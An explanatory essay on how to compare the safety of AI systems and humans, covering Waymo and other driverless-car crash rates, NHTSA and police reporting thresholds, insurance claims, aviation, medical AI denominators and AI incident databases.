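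Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, tried to improve on the claim by sorting the same crashes by type of driver error. According to their employer's summary, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, only about a third of the crashes came from mistakes that automated cars should avoid simply because they see better and can't be drunk or asleep. To avoid the rest, designers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of other goals, such as speed. The technology site Fudzilla reports that an industry group replied that 72% of the crashes were avoidable by the study's own numbers if one included speeding and other traffic violations. The industry has a point, since a company can program a car to obey the speed limit. But both numbers cover only the human crashes that would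 be avoided, not any new crashes that automated cars would cause.

### Why a rate per mile already counts successes

Leaving human successes out of an error share makes automation look better than the evidence warrants. In 2018 the human factors researcher Peter Hancock extended this complaint to driving in Government Technology's *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers*. He argued that researchers need a "non-collision rate" for both humans and machines, because a crash count means something different if drivers had a billion chances to crash than if they had a trillion.

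The main reply is that a crash rate per mile already includes the non-collisions, because every mile without a crash goes into the denominator. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told Congress to look past the 94% to the American rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles, which already reflects the deaths that drivers avoided.

Nor does anyone have to count Hancock's chances to crash. The crash rate can be split into two parts:

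> crashes per mile = hazards per mile × chance that a hazard becomes a crash

If people and machines drive the same kind of miles, they meet about the same number of outside hazards per mile. Dividing one crash rate by the other cancels that number and leaves the ratio of their chances of crashing when they meet a hazard. A driver who recovers well is less likely to crash at each hazard and therefore has a lower crash rate. If the miles differ, the hazards don't cancel, and the comparison needs matched miles because counting human recoveries would not correct for the difference.

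The accident rate for flying also already reflects every malfunction the crews handled. By Holbrook's numbers, there were 388 accidents in 244 million departures, or 1.59 per million. An airline with a long record of pilotless flights could compare its own accident rate with that one without knowing whether pilots had intervened 48 million times or not at all.

No airline has a record of flying without pilots. A pilotless airliner would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate was no higher than 1.59 per million. Until then, its designers have to predict how safe it will be, and a prediction that leaves out what pilots do is suspect for the reasons Holbrook and colleagues give. Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a driver, so its crash rate can be measured in the cities it serves, but its crash rate on snowy country roads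 would still have to be predicted.

Machine successes also go uncounted, such as when a driverless car brakes for a cyclist. On the flight that ended in the Hudson, software that limits how steeply the wing can meet the air helped prevent a stall, and investigators said it had played a positive role. The FAA working group also credits terrain warning systems with significantly reducing the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground. Comparing millions of human recoveries with a list of machine failures would be Uber's mistake in reverse.

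### Where the objection still holds

Accident reviews start with cases that went badly, so they have the same weakness as error shares. The consultancy site Visual Expert cites a 2009 analysis of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which attributed the cause to a person. The FAA working group found that investigators had identified a manual flying error in more than 60% of the accidents it reviewed. Judging how dangerous such errors are also requires knowing how often pilots make them and still land safely, so the group compared the accidents with audits of normal flights.

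In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, the software could only match or improve on the human outcome, because every crash had already killed someone. The study could not include situations in which a person avoided a fatal crash and the software would not have, so it can't establish that the software has a lower death rate.

The objection also applies to supervised operation, such as when drivers correct their cars' driver-assistance systems. The NTSB noted in 2026 that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash, so even failures can go unrecorded.

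A rate also leaves out whatever people do beyond the task it measures. Some of the pilots Holbrook and colleagues interviewed described helping other crews, for example by announcing a bird strike on the shared frequency to warn the aircraft behind. The warning does nothing for the crew's own flight, so any benefit shows up in the safety record of other flights. If an airline replaced that crew with a system that flew equally well but never warned anyone, the airline's accident rate would stay the same while the risk to other airlines' flights rose.

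Robotaxis that block emergency vehicles are a similar case, and Koopman's testimony also describes some that ran over charged fire hoses or dragged fallen power lines along a street. Someone may die because a robotaxi delayed a fire engine. Human drivers block fire engines too, and nobody has a reliable rate for either. But if humans are better at getting out of the way, comparing only crashes will favour the robotaxis.

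## The case that incident reports cannot support a comparison

Slotkin thinks safety records hide many human failures, and Holbrook's team thinks they hide most human successes. Lin and colleagues argue that records gathered for monitoring or compliance can't show whether humans or AI are safer, because nobody designed them for comparison.

One of their main examples is California's disengagement reports. Companies testing self-driving cars in the state had to report their test miles and each disengagement, when the automation switched off or the test driver took over. California's motor vehicle department says the reports describe each company's own activity and are not a comparison between companies, though readers may be tempted to divide disengagements by miles and rank the companies by the result.

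Three of the four mismatches that Lin and colleagues describe apply to California's disengagement reports. A disengagement is not a crash, and a nervous test driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car, so the count is a poor measure of how safely the car drives (construct). Companies chose their own routes, and some routes are easier than others (domain). Companies also had different reporting practices, and the reports left out testing on private roads and in other states (capture). The remaining mismatch, exposure, affects the federal crash reports, which don't include mileage. California's reports did include mileage but still couldn't support a ranking. They are even less useful for comparing the cars with human drivers, because someone driving alone has no one to take over.

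### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that states what properties evidence must have to support a particular claim. The evaluator works back from the claim to the data it needs, rather than starting with whatever data exist. The contract has five terms because it separates governance from capture. The last column of the table applies them to an invented claim, that driverless taxis in Phoenix injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

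| Term | What the evaluator has to state | For the Phoenix claim |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability in the claim, and why the measured event represents it | Injury crashes with no human in the taxi who could take over |
| Exposure | The opportunities that make up the denominator | Miles driven by the taxis and by people |
| Domain | The places and conditions the claim covers | The Phoenix streets where the taxis operate |
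| Capture | How events enter the data, and how someone classifies them | Company reports for taxis, police records for people, and what each leaves out |
| Governance | Who holds the data, who chose the benchmark and who can check the result | Whether anyone outside the company can repeat the analysis |

Governance is a separate term because the company that runs an AI system usually has the best data on it and also the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would still let companies take part, since excluding them would often make a proper evaluation impossible, but they want outsiders to audit and repeat the work where possible. They also want companies to plan for evaluation before deployment, because exposure data that nobody collected at the time may be impossible to recover.

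The contract is a sensible checklist, but Lin and colleagues have not tested it, and it doesn't specify how close a match has to be, so a sceptic could use it to reject almost any comparison outside a randomised trial. A mismatched comparison can still show which side is safer if its result is conservative.

### One set of harms, three rates

Santoro, a professor of management, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. In some fields, nobody has agreed on what to count. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files people make or the number of people who see them, and no registry tracks either. Nearly all of the largest US companies use software to process job applications, but they don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences.

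Santoro considers medicine the hardest case and suggests three possible denominators. One is the model output, which is anything the AI generates, such as a risk score, even if no clinician sees it. Another is the AI-assisted decision, a documented case of a clinician responding to an AI's recommendation. The broadest is the patient encounter, which counts if an AI was active in any capacity.

Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patient stays in a year, with AI active in all of them. Each stay generates 150 outputs and three AI-assisted decisions. Thirty patients are harmed that year.

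| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 50 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 150 |

If the supplier made the software produce twice as many background scores, the rate per output would halve without making any patient safer. Doctors produce no model outputs, so only the other two denominators have a human equivalent. Suppose a similar hospital without AI also harms 30 patients in 20,000 stays. The two hospitals are equally safe per stay, but comparing the AI's rate per output with the doctors' rate per stay would make the AI look 150 times safer.

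Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a stay in which the AI did something trivial the same weight as one in which it drove the main judgement. Decisions are more informative, and hospitals could count them if their records marked which ones an AI had contributed to. Santoro points out that even then the rate would not show that the AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a controlled comparison with care that did not use the AI.

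### Whether driving escapes the problem

Santoro exempts driving from the problem, but few companies publish the mileage that would justify this exemption. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Teoh and colleagues found 159 police-reportable crashes across all companies, including crashes in supervised operation. Only the 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos had corresponding mileage, so they could not calculate a rate for the other 95.

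Estimates for the whole industry are a poor substitute. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put Waymo's share at about 49% of the industry's miles and 68% of the federal crash reports. Taken at face value, Waymo has more than twice as many reports per mile as the rest of the industry combined. But differences in the roads the companies drive on, the share of their miles driven with safety drivers, or how fully they report could each produce that gap.

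Driving is still in a better position than medicine, because most researchers accept miles as a reasonable unit and companies can measure them. Several carmakers have pooled their mileage data for a study of driver-assistance systems by MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation. The study found that such data make robust safety analysis feasible. Santoro is right that the denominator exists, but most companies do not share it.

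### How incidents get into a public database

Two of the best-known public lists of AI failures are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor 9,218. Both rely mainly on news articles. Contributors send articles to the AIID, usually after happening to read about an incident, and editors decide what qualifies. 123 named people account for 84% of submissions. The OECD uses language models to sort articles from a news-monitoring service, and it may list an incident twice if the articles about it appear more than four days apart.

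An incident has to pass six steps to enter an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive. The record then has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply, so if half of the remaining incidents passed each step, only one in 64 would reach the database.

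Some kinds of incident are much more likely to be recorded than others. When a US chatbot produces something shocking that goes viral, the incident has a good chance of being recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No one affected can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Slow harms also tend to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependent on an AI system rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

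Companies often know the most about their own failures, but they have a reason to keep quiet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a company's written record of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. McGregor founded the AIID and hoped companies would contribute to a shared pool of incident data, but after eight years they largely have not.

### What a rising count can mean

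The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

> recorded incidents = uses of AI × harm per use × recording probability

A count can therefore double even while AI becomes safer, if harm per use halves and use quadruples.

Press attention does not have to follow risk. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while the accidents became less frequent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, suggests that public interest in AI inflates the AIID's count but that individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, in which case a flat count could conceal growing harm.

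Incident counts are no better for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could rank this high even if its products were safer than most.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm in one kind of incident, where a chatbot encourages a US user's suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They had a language model search the AIID for cases, and it counted two in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described a broad pattern, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

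They then estimated from usage data that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

Both percentages are uncertain. They come from OpenAI's grading of its own models on difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied them to every chatbot and every relevant conversation, which probably overstates the totals. They estimate only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. But even this rough estimate is more informative than the 5,000-fold increase.

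### There is no matching list of human failures

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts an event only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A doctor who misreads a scan without using AI can't appear in it. Because such a database never records purely human errors, a ratio of AI to human errors calculated from it alone is meaningless. Someone who sees more than a thousand AI failures and no human ones could easily conclude that AI is more dangerous.

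The guide's rule for near misses also counts against AI. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, the AIID can list this as a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the incident usually doesn't qualify. This makes sense for an archive of AI failures, but the resulting count leaves out most of the AI's own recoveries.

Failures that nobody traces to AI make it look better than it is. Most cars with driver-assistance systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples involving Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of one in Philadelphia from federal investigators after a month. If a manufacturer can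 take a month to learn of a death, it may never learn of many minor crashes.

Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel. Researchers who study driving can reduce underreporting by counting only serious crashes, but this is harder with a list that mixes fraud, discrimination and physical injury. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of the same ten AIID incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

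### What counts can still do

The people who run the AIID don't present it as a measure of safety. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to use its counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator and a clear account of what the database misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists other uses for incident reports, including finding new risks and preventing past harms from happening again.

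Incident reports can be enough to identify a fault that needs fixing, even without a denominator. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of their vehicles obstructing emergency services, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The regulator did not need to know whether human drivers obstruct fire engines more often, because a company can fix a fault in its software either way.

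Accounting for exposure can also make some comparisons over time possible. Mengesha and colleagues found that federal reports of self-driving car incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that mileage more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They argue that trends like this are more reliable than absolute rates because a constant bias cancels out in a year-to-year comparison.

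The bias may not have stayed constant here. In June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents. This change could explain the entire fall only if it removed about three-quarters of the reports that companies would otherwise have filed in the rest of the year. That is possible, since Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the earlier reports too minor for the police. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 91% probability that mileage rose while the rate fell, but they allowed for an error of only about 10% in the incident counts.

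Even with a reliable trend, an analyst could compare self-driving cars only with their own past. A comparison with people also needs a human rate for the same kind of event, and an estimate of how many events each record misses. Such estimates exist in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that the US reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, so an analyst can divide the recorded number by 0.91 to estimate the true one. No one has a comparable figure for the AIID or the OECD monitor.

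## Whether crash records count the same events for both

Researchers who study driving can at least estimate how many human crashes go unrecorded, but they can still reach opposite answers if they count different events for human drivers and automated cars. Cummings concluded that Waymo's cars had about four times the crash rate of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, explain where that result came from in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

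In San Francisco, Waymo had reported 16.5 crashes per million driverless miles, about four times the national rate of 4.1 crashed vehicles per million miles of human driving in police records. But Waymo had to report any contact that caused damage, and few people call the police about a scratch. When Kusano and colleagues counted only the Waymo crashes with a police report, the rate fell to 1.7, which was 71% lower than the 5.86 for human drivers in the same city. Most of the change came from counting the same kind of event for both, though the 71% is very uncertain because only three Waymo crashes had a police report.

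### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules for reporting crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. For a self-driving car, the company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a tow truck removes any of the vehicles, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below $1,000, the company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

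A company must report a crash once it hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A human driver risks far less by not reporting minor damage such as a dented door.

Before June 16, 2025, companies had to report self-driving car crashes however minor the damage. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a self-driving car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no hospital visit or tow. The company had to report that crash under the old rules but not under the new ones. According to a notice in the Federal Register, NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information,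 which should reduce duplicate reports.

The new $1,000 damage threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, but IIHS points out that driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a light bump can damage, so the same bump is more likely to exceed the threshold. This makes the AI's crash count too high relative to the human one.

The new wording also leaves a small gap in the other direction, although Waymo says companies must report every crash involving an alleged injury. Suppose another car runs into a robotaxi, a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, and the damage is under $1,000. If no airbag opened and no vehicle was towed, neither the five-day rule nor the monthly rule covers the crash. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, and there are probably few of them, but any that are missing would make its injury rate look better than it is.

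### What human drivers report

Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage. Teoh and colleagues report that the limit was $1,000 in California and Texas but only $300 in Arizona at the time of their study. Police records also usually leave out crashes in car parks and driveways. Many drivers don't report even the crashes they are supposed to, and IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

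Those estimates come from the federal study by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, the source of the 60% and 32% figures mentioned earlier. They combined police records with insurance claims and a nationally representative phone survey, which can pick up crashes that the police never heard about. (Waymo's page gives the property-damage figure as 69.7% in one place, probably a misprint for 59.7%.)

The estimate of how many damage-only crashes go unreported is much less certain than it looks. Kusano and colleagues compare it with one by Blanco and colleagues, who used data from volunteers' cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Blanco and colleagues had fewer participants, but they estimated that drivers fail to report 84% of these crashes. An analyst using that figure would multiply the police count by 6.25 instead of 2.5, so the choice of estimate could change the human benchmark for minor crashes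 by a factor of 2.5.

Agencies often publish the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them, which can also lead to a mistaken comparison. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

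### How the IIHS researchers matched the two records

After merging duplicate records, Teoh and colleagues had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded 88 that didn't happen on a public road, 107 in which a person was driving, and 76 that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car. These groups overlapped, so the exclusions removed 239 incidents in all. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

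Teoh and colleagues counted a crash against the AI even if a human supervisor took over at the last moment to try to avoid it. Excluding those crashes would have hidden some of the AI's failures.

They judged whether each remaining crash was police-reportable by imagining the car without its expensive sensors or the company name on its side. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but usually not if someone had only complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes (22%), of which they had marked 80 "yes" and 79 "maybe".

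The overall result for driverless Waymos was the 68% reduction described earlier, but it varied a lot between cities.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
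| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All areas | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Waymo was safer there. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

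San Francisco has enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, but its human benchmark is questionable. Human drivers there had about half as many recorded crashes per mile as in Phoenix, yet the two cities' injury crash rates were nearly the same, at 1.27 and 1.33 per million miles. Either drivers around San Francisco have far fewer minor crashes or the police record far fewer of them. Kusano and colleagues favour the second explanation because California's records contain unusually few damage-only crashes for each injury crash. Arizona's $300 threshold probably also accounts for some of the difference.

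If San Francisco had as many recorded crashes for each injury crash as Phoenix does, its human crash rate would be about 4.4, and Waymo's reduction would be 65% instead of 35%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix. Those figures are based on only five Waymo crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix, but they suggest that the cities differ more in how they record crashes than in how well Waymo drives.

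### How much the 68% could move

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* calls the researchers' method "statistical gymnastics". Some adjustment was unavoidable, and the researchers checked their judgement against the federal data, which sometimes contain a note that the police were involved. Such a note appeared for 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those they had rejected. We would expect this order if their judgement was sound.

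Teoh and colleagues also take this as a sign that they counted too many Waymo crashes, because many of the crashes they kept did not involve police. That seems too favorable to their method. Police were involved in 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected, or about 92. Adding the police-involved crashes they kept gives about 180, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's total rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%. This correction may be too large, since police involvement doesn't always lead to a report. Officers may come only to clear a blocked road.

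The error on the human side could be much bigger, because real drivers don't always report what a reasonable person would. As an illustration, suppose the police never hear about half of the human crashes that a reasonable person would report. The true human rate would then be 8.12 per million miles instead of 4.06:

> 1 − (1.28 / 8.12) = 0.84, or 84% fewer crashes

If a third of human drivers' crashes were missing from the records, the reduction would be 79%. Half is probably too high, because the national estimate of unreported crashes includes bumps that nobody has to report, and the researchers had already removed those from Waymo's count. But any correction for unreported human crashes increases Waymo's lead.

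Reading every report also takes a lot of work, and Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. Axios reports that researchers want the federal data to use the same injury scales as other crash databases, so that nobody has to infer severity from a company's description.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

Doyeon Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines whether self-driving cars have different kinds of crashes from human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang took 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that files reports, and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the incidents by type from the companies' descriptions.

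Jang removed trivial crashes in two ways. One kept only crashes that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag, and the other applied a version of the reasonable-person test. Jang accepted a difference between humans and AI only if it appeared with both methods.

Two differences passed. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56.

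Single-vehicle crashes could become a smaller share of robotaxi crashes without becoming any rarer, for example if other drivers began running into robotaxis twice as often. Teoh and colleagues had mileage data for Waymo and found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. For the other companies, only the share of each crash type is known.

Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of vehicles drives from the crashes themselves. In a rear-end crash, one vehicle runs into another that usually did little to cause it. The more a fleet drives, the more often other people will run into it, so the number of times it is struck can stand in for its mileage. The measure is

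> ratio = rear-end crashes in which the fleet's car was striking / rear-end crashes in which it was struck

For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles in rear-end crashes is one, because every such crash between two of them has one of each. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle.

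This method assumes that a fleet's driving style doesn't affect how often others hit it. Suppose human drivers hit 100 cars from behind over some distance and are hit from behind 100 times. A robotaxi fleet covers the same distance and hits 24 cars, but it brakes so sharply that other drivers hit it 200 times. Its ratio of cars hit to times hit is 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers, so the method estimates that it hits other cars 88% less often than people do. The true figure is 76%, since it hit 24 cars over the same distance in which people hit 100, and the fleet was also hit twice as often as they were.

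Waymo's mileage makes it possible to test the assumption. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos had struck another car twice and been struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymos were struck 40% less often than human-driven cars and struck others 91% less often. So there is no sign that sharp braking inflated the ratio's denominator, and the method made Waymo look slightly worse than the per-mile comparison did. But two crashes are very few to rely on, and nobody can run the same test on companies that keep their mileage private.

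### Tow trucks and empty cars

A tow is a poor guide to how badly a robotaxi was damaged, though it usually suggests serious damage to other cars. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Self-driving cars are usually the ones hit, often while standing still, so damage alone wouldn't produce such a large difference. Jang attributes it to fleet operators collecting a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, which may only mean that a sensor has come out of alignment.

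Backing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for people if any tow makes a crash "serious". But driverless cars have no serious backing crashes if only a tow of the other vehicle counts. Including tow-aways makes the AI look more dangerous than it is, so Kusano and colleagues leave them out of their comparison.

Empty cars, by contrast, lower injury figures. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) quotes a letter on this point to a Senate committee from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group. The group found that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved no passengers. Its president, Cathy Chase, argued that an empty car lowers the injury rate "by default", however well or badly it drives. She also called it "incongruous" to claim a safety benefit from these crashes when the cars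 are meant to carry people.

Jang estimated how much empty cars contribute to the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes. In 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among the 80 crashes in which the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%. Using only those crashes reduces the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. The correction isn't perfect, because a car with a passenger may be on a different kind of road or driving at a different speed from one on its way to a pickup.

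The 42% figure describes how often a crash causes an injury, while Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes also reflects having fewer crashes, so 42% can't simply be taken off that reduction. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect on a rate per mile. Of the 31 empty Waymos in their sample, six were in crashes that caused an injury or whose severity was unknown, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied ones. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, the total for both groups would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising Waymo's known injury crashes by the same proportion would change its reduction from 81% to about 74%.

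Waymo replied to Hawkins that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians, and that empty cars alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction. These calculations support the second point. Waymo also regards having fewer people at risk as part of the benefit, which is reasonable if the claim is about injuries per mile but less so if it is about how well the software drives. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit could shrink or reverse if empty robotaxis increased traffic.

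It is harder to accept the letter's other statistic, that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the share at 30% for Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes and 31% for those of human drivers. Among all 736 incidents, including the trivial ones, it was 36%. The letter may have used a broader definition, such as any contact with the back of the car.

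### Who writes the reports

The companies write the crash descriptions that both Jang and Teoh's team relied on. To measure the effect, Jang asked the language model to judge which vehicle had struck the other from the geometry of the contact alone. In 26 crashes, a separate field in the federal data indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model's answer matched that field in only seven. The company's framing in the text seems to have influenced the model, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault. Jang therefore calculated the ratio of 0.121 from the separate field.

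Descriptions also leave things out. The model marked 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed as too minor to report because the description never mentioned the airbag. It did the same with nearly half of the crashes for which another field named a police agency. A researcher who relies only on the text will therefore count too few serious AI crashes, which makes the AI look safer. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by treating any airbag noted in the data as decisive. But nearly all the descriptions they read had redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely.

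Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" in the driver-type field for a car with nobody at the wheel, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, so an analyst who treated those records as the whole industry would be studying almost only Waymo.

### Why minor crashes stay inconclusive

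Kusano and colleagues added the human crashes missing from police reports, whereas Teoh's team had removed Waymo's minor crashes. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are missing, so they divided the police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68. In their comparison with Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, this raised the human benchmark from 1.92 to 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo still uses the 32% estimate but says that it can't easily put a confidence interval on it and that a national estimate may not fit every city.

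The approach works much less well for crashes with any damage at all. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with several human benchmarks and got very different results depending on the benchmark.

| Human benchmark for crashes of any severity | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported crashes | 10.5 | 16.5 | 57% higher |
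| Police records for all Waymo's areas, adjusted in the same way | 9.7 | 8.8 | 9% lower |
| Volunteers across the US with cameras and sensors in their cars | 20.2 | 10.2 | 49% lower |
| Vehicles in San Francisco with recording equipment, mostly used for ride-hailing | 64.9 | 19.4 | 70% lower |

Waymo's rate changes between rows because the areas differ and some comparisons exclude parked cars. The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of six. California's police records contain few minor crashes, so the lower rate is probably an underestimate. The higher rate is probably too high, because the researchers who watched the recordings also counted events such as hitting a kerb without damaging the car. Kusano and colleagues say that, on a cautious reading, nobody can draw a conclusion until better benchmarks exist.

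They also tried leaving out Waymo crashes in which neither vehicle's speed changed by at least 1 mph. That removed about half of Waymo's crashes and raised the reduction from 9% to 54%. But they couldn't remove the same light bumps from the human figures, so this comparison favours Waymo to the extent that the human figures include them. Waymo says 41% of its reported crashes still involve a change in speed of less than 1 mph, and that a reliable human benchmark for these isn't currently possible. This is a good reason to judge its cars on more serious crashes, where the benchmarks are better and the harm is greater.

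### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police or how a company described the crash. A third-party liability claim is a demand for money from someone who says the insured driver damaged their property or injured them. That person has the same reason to claim whether a human or an AI was driving.

Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims to study 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles, in a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the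 reductions were 86% and 90%.

The counts are small. If the human rate is treated as fixed, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 77% to 95% with nine claims and 71% to 99% with two. Both intervals are still well above zero. The property-damage result matters most here because it covers the kind of harm for which police records are weakest. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone was sitting in the Waymo.

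Insurance claims also miss some minor crashes. Two human drivers can settle a dent in cash without telling their insurers, which is harder to do with an empty robotaxi. People may also be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver. Both effects would make Waymo look worse relative to human drivers, so the true reductions could be larger than those reported.

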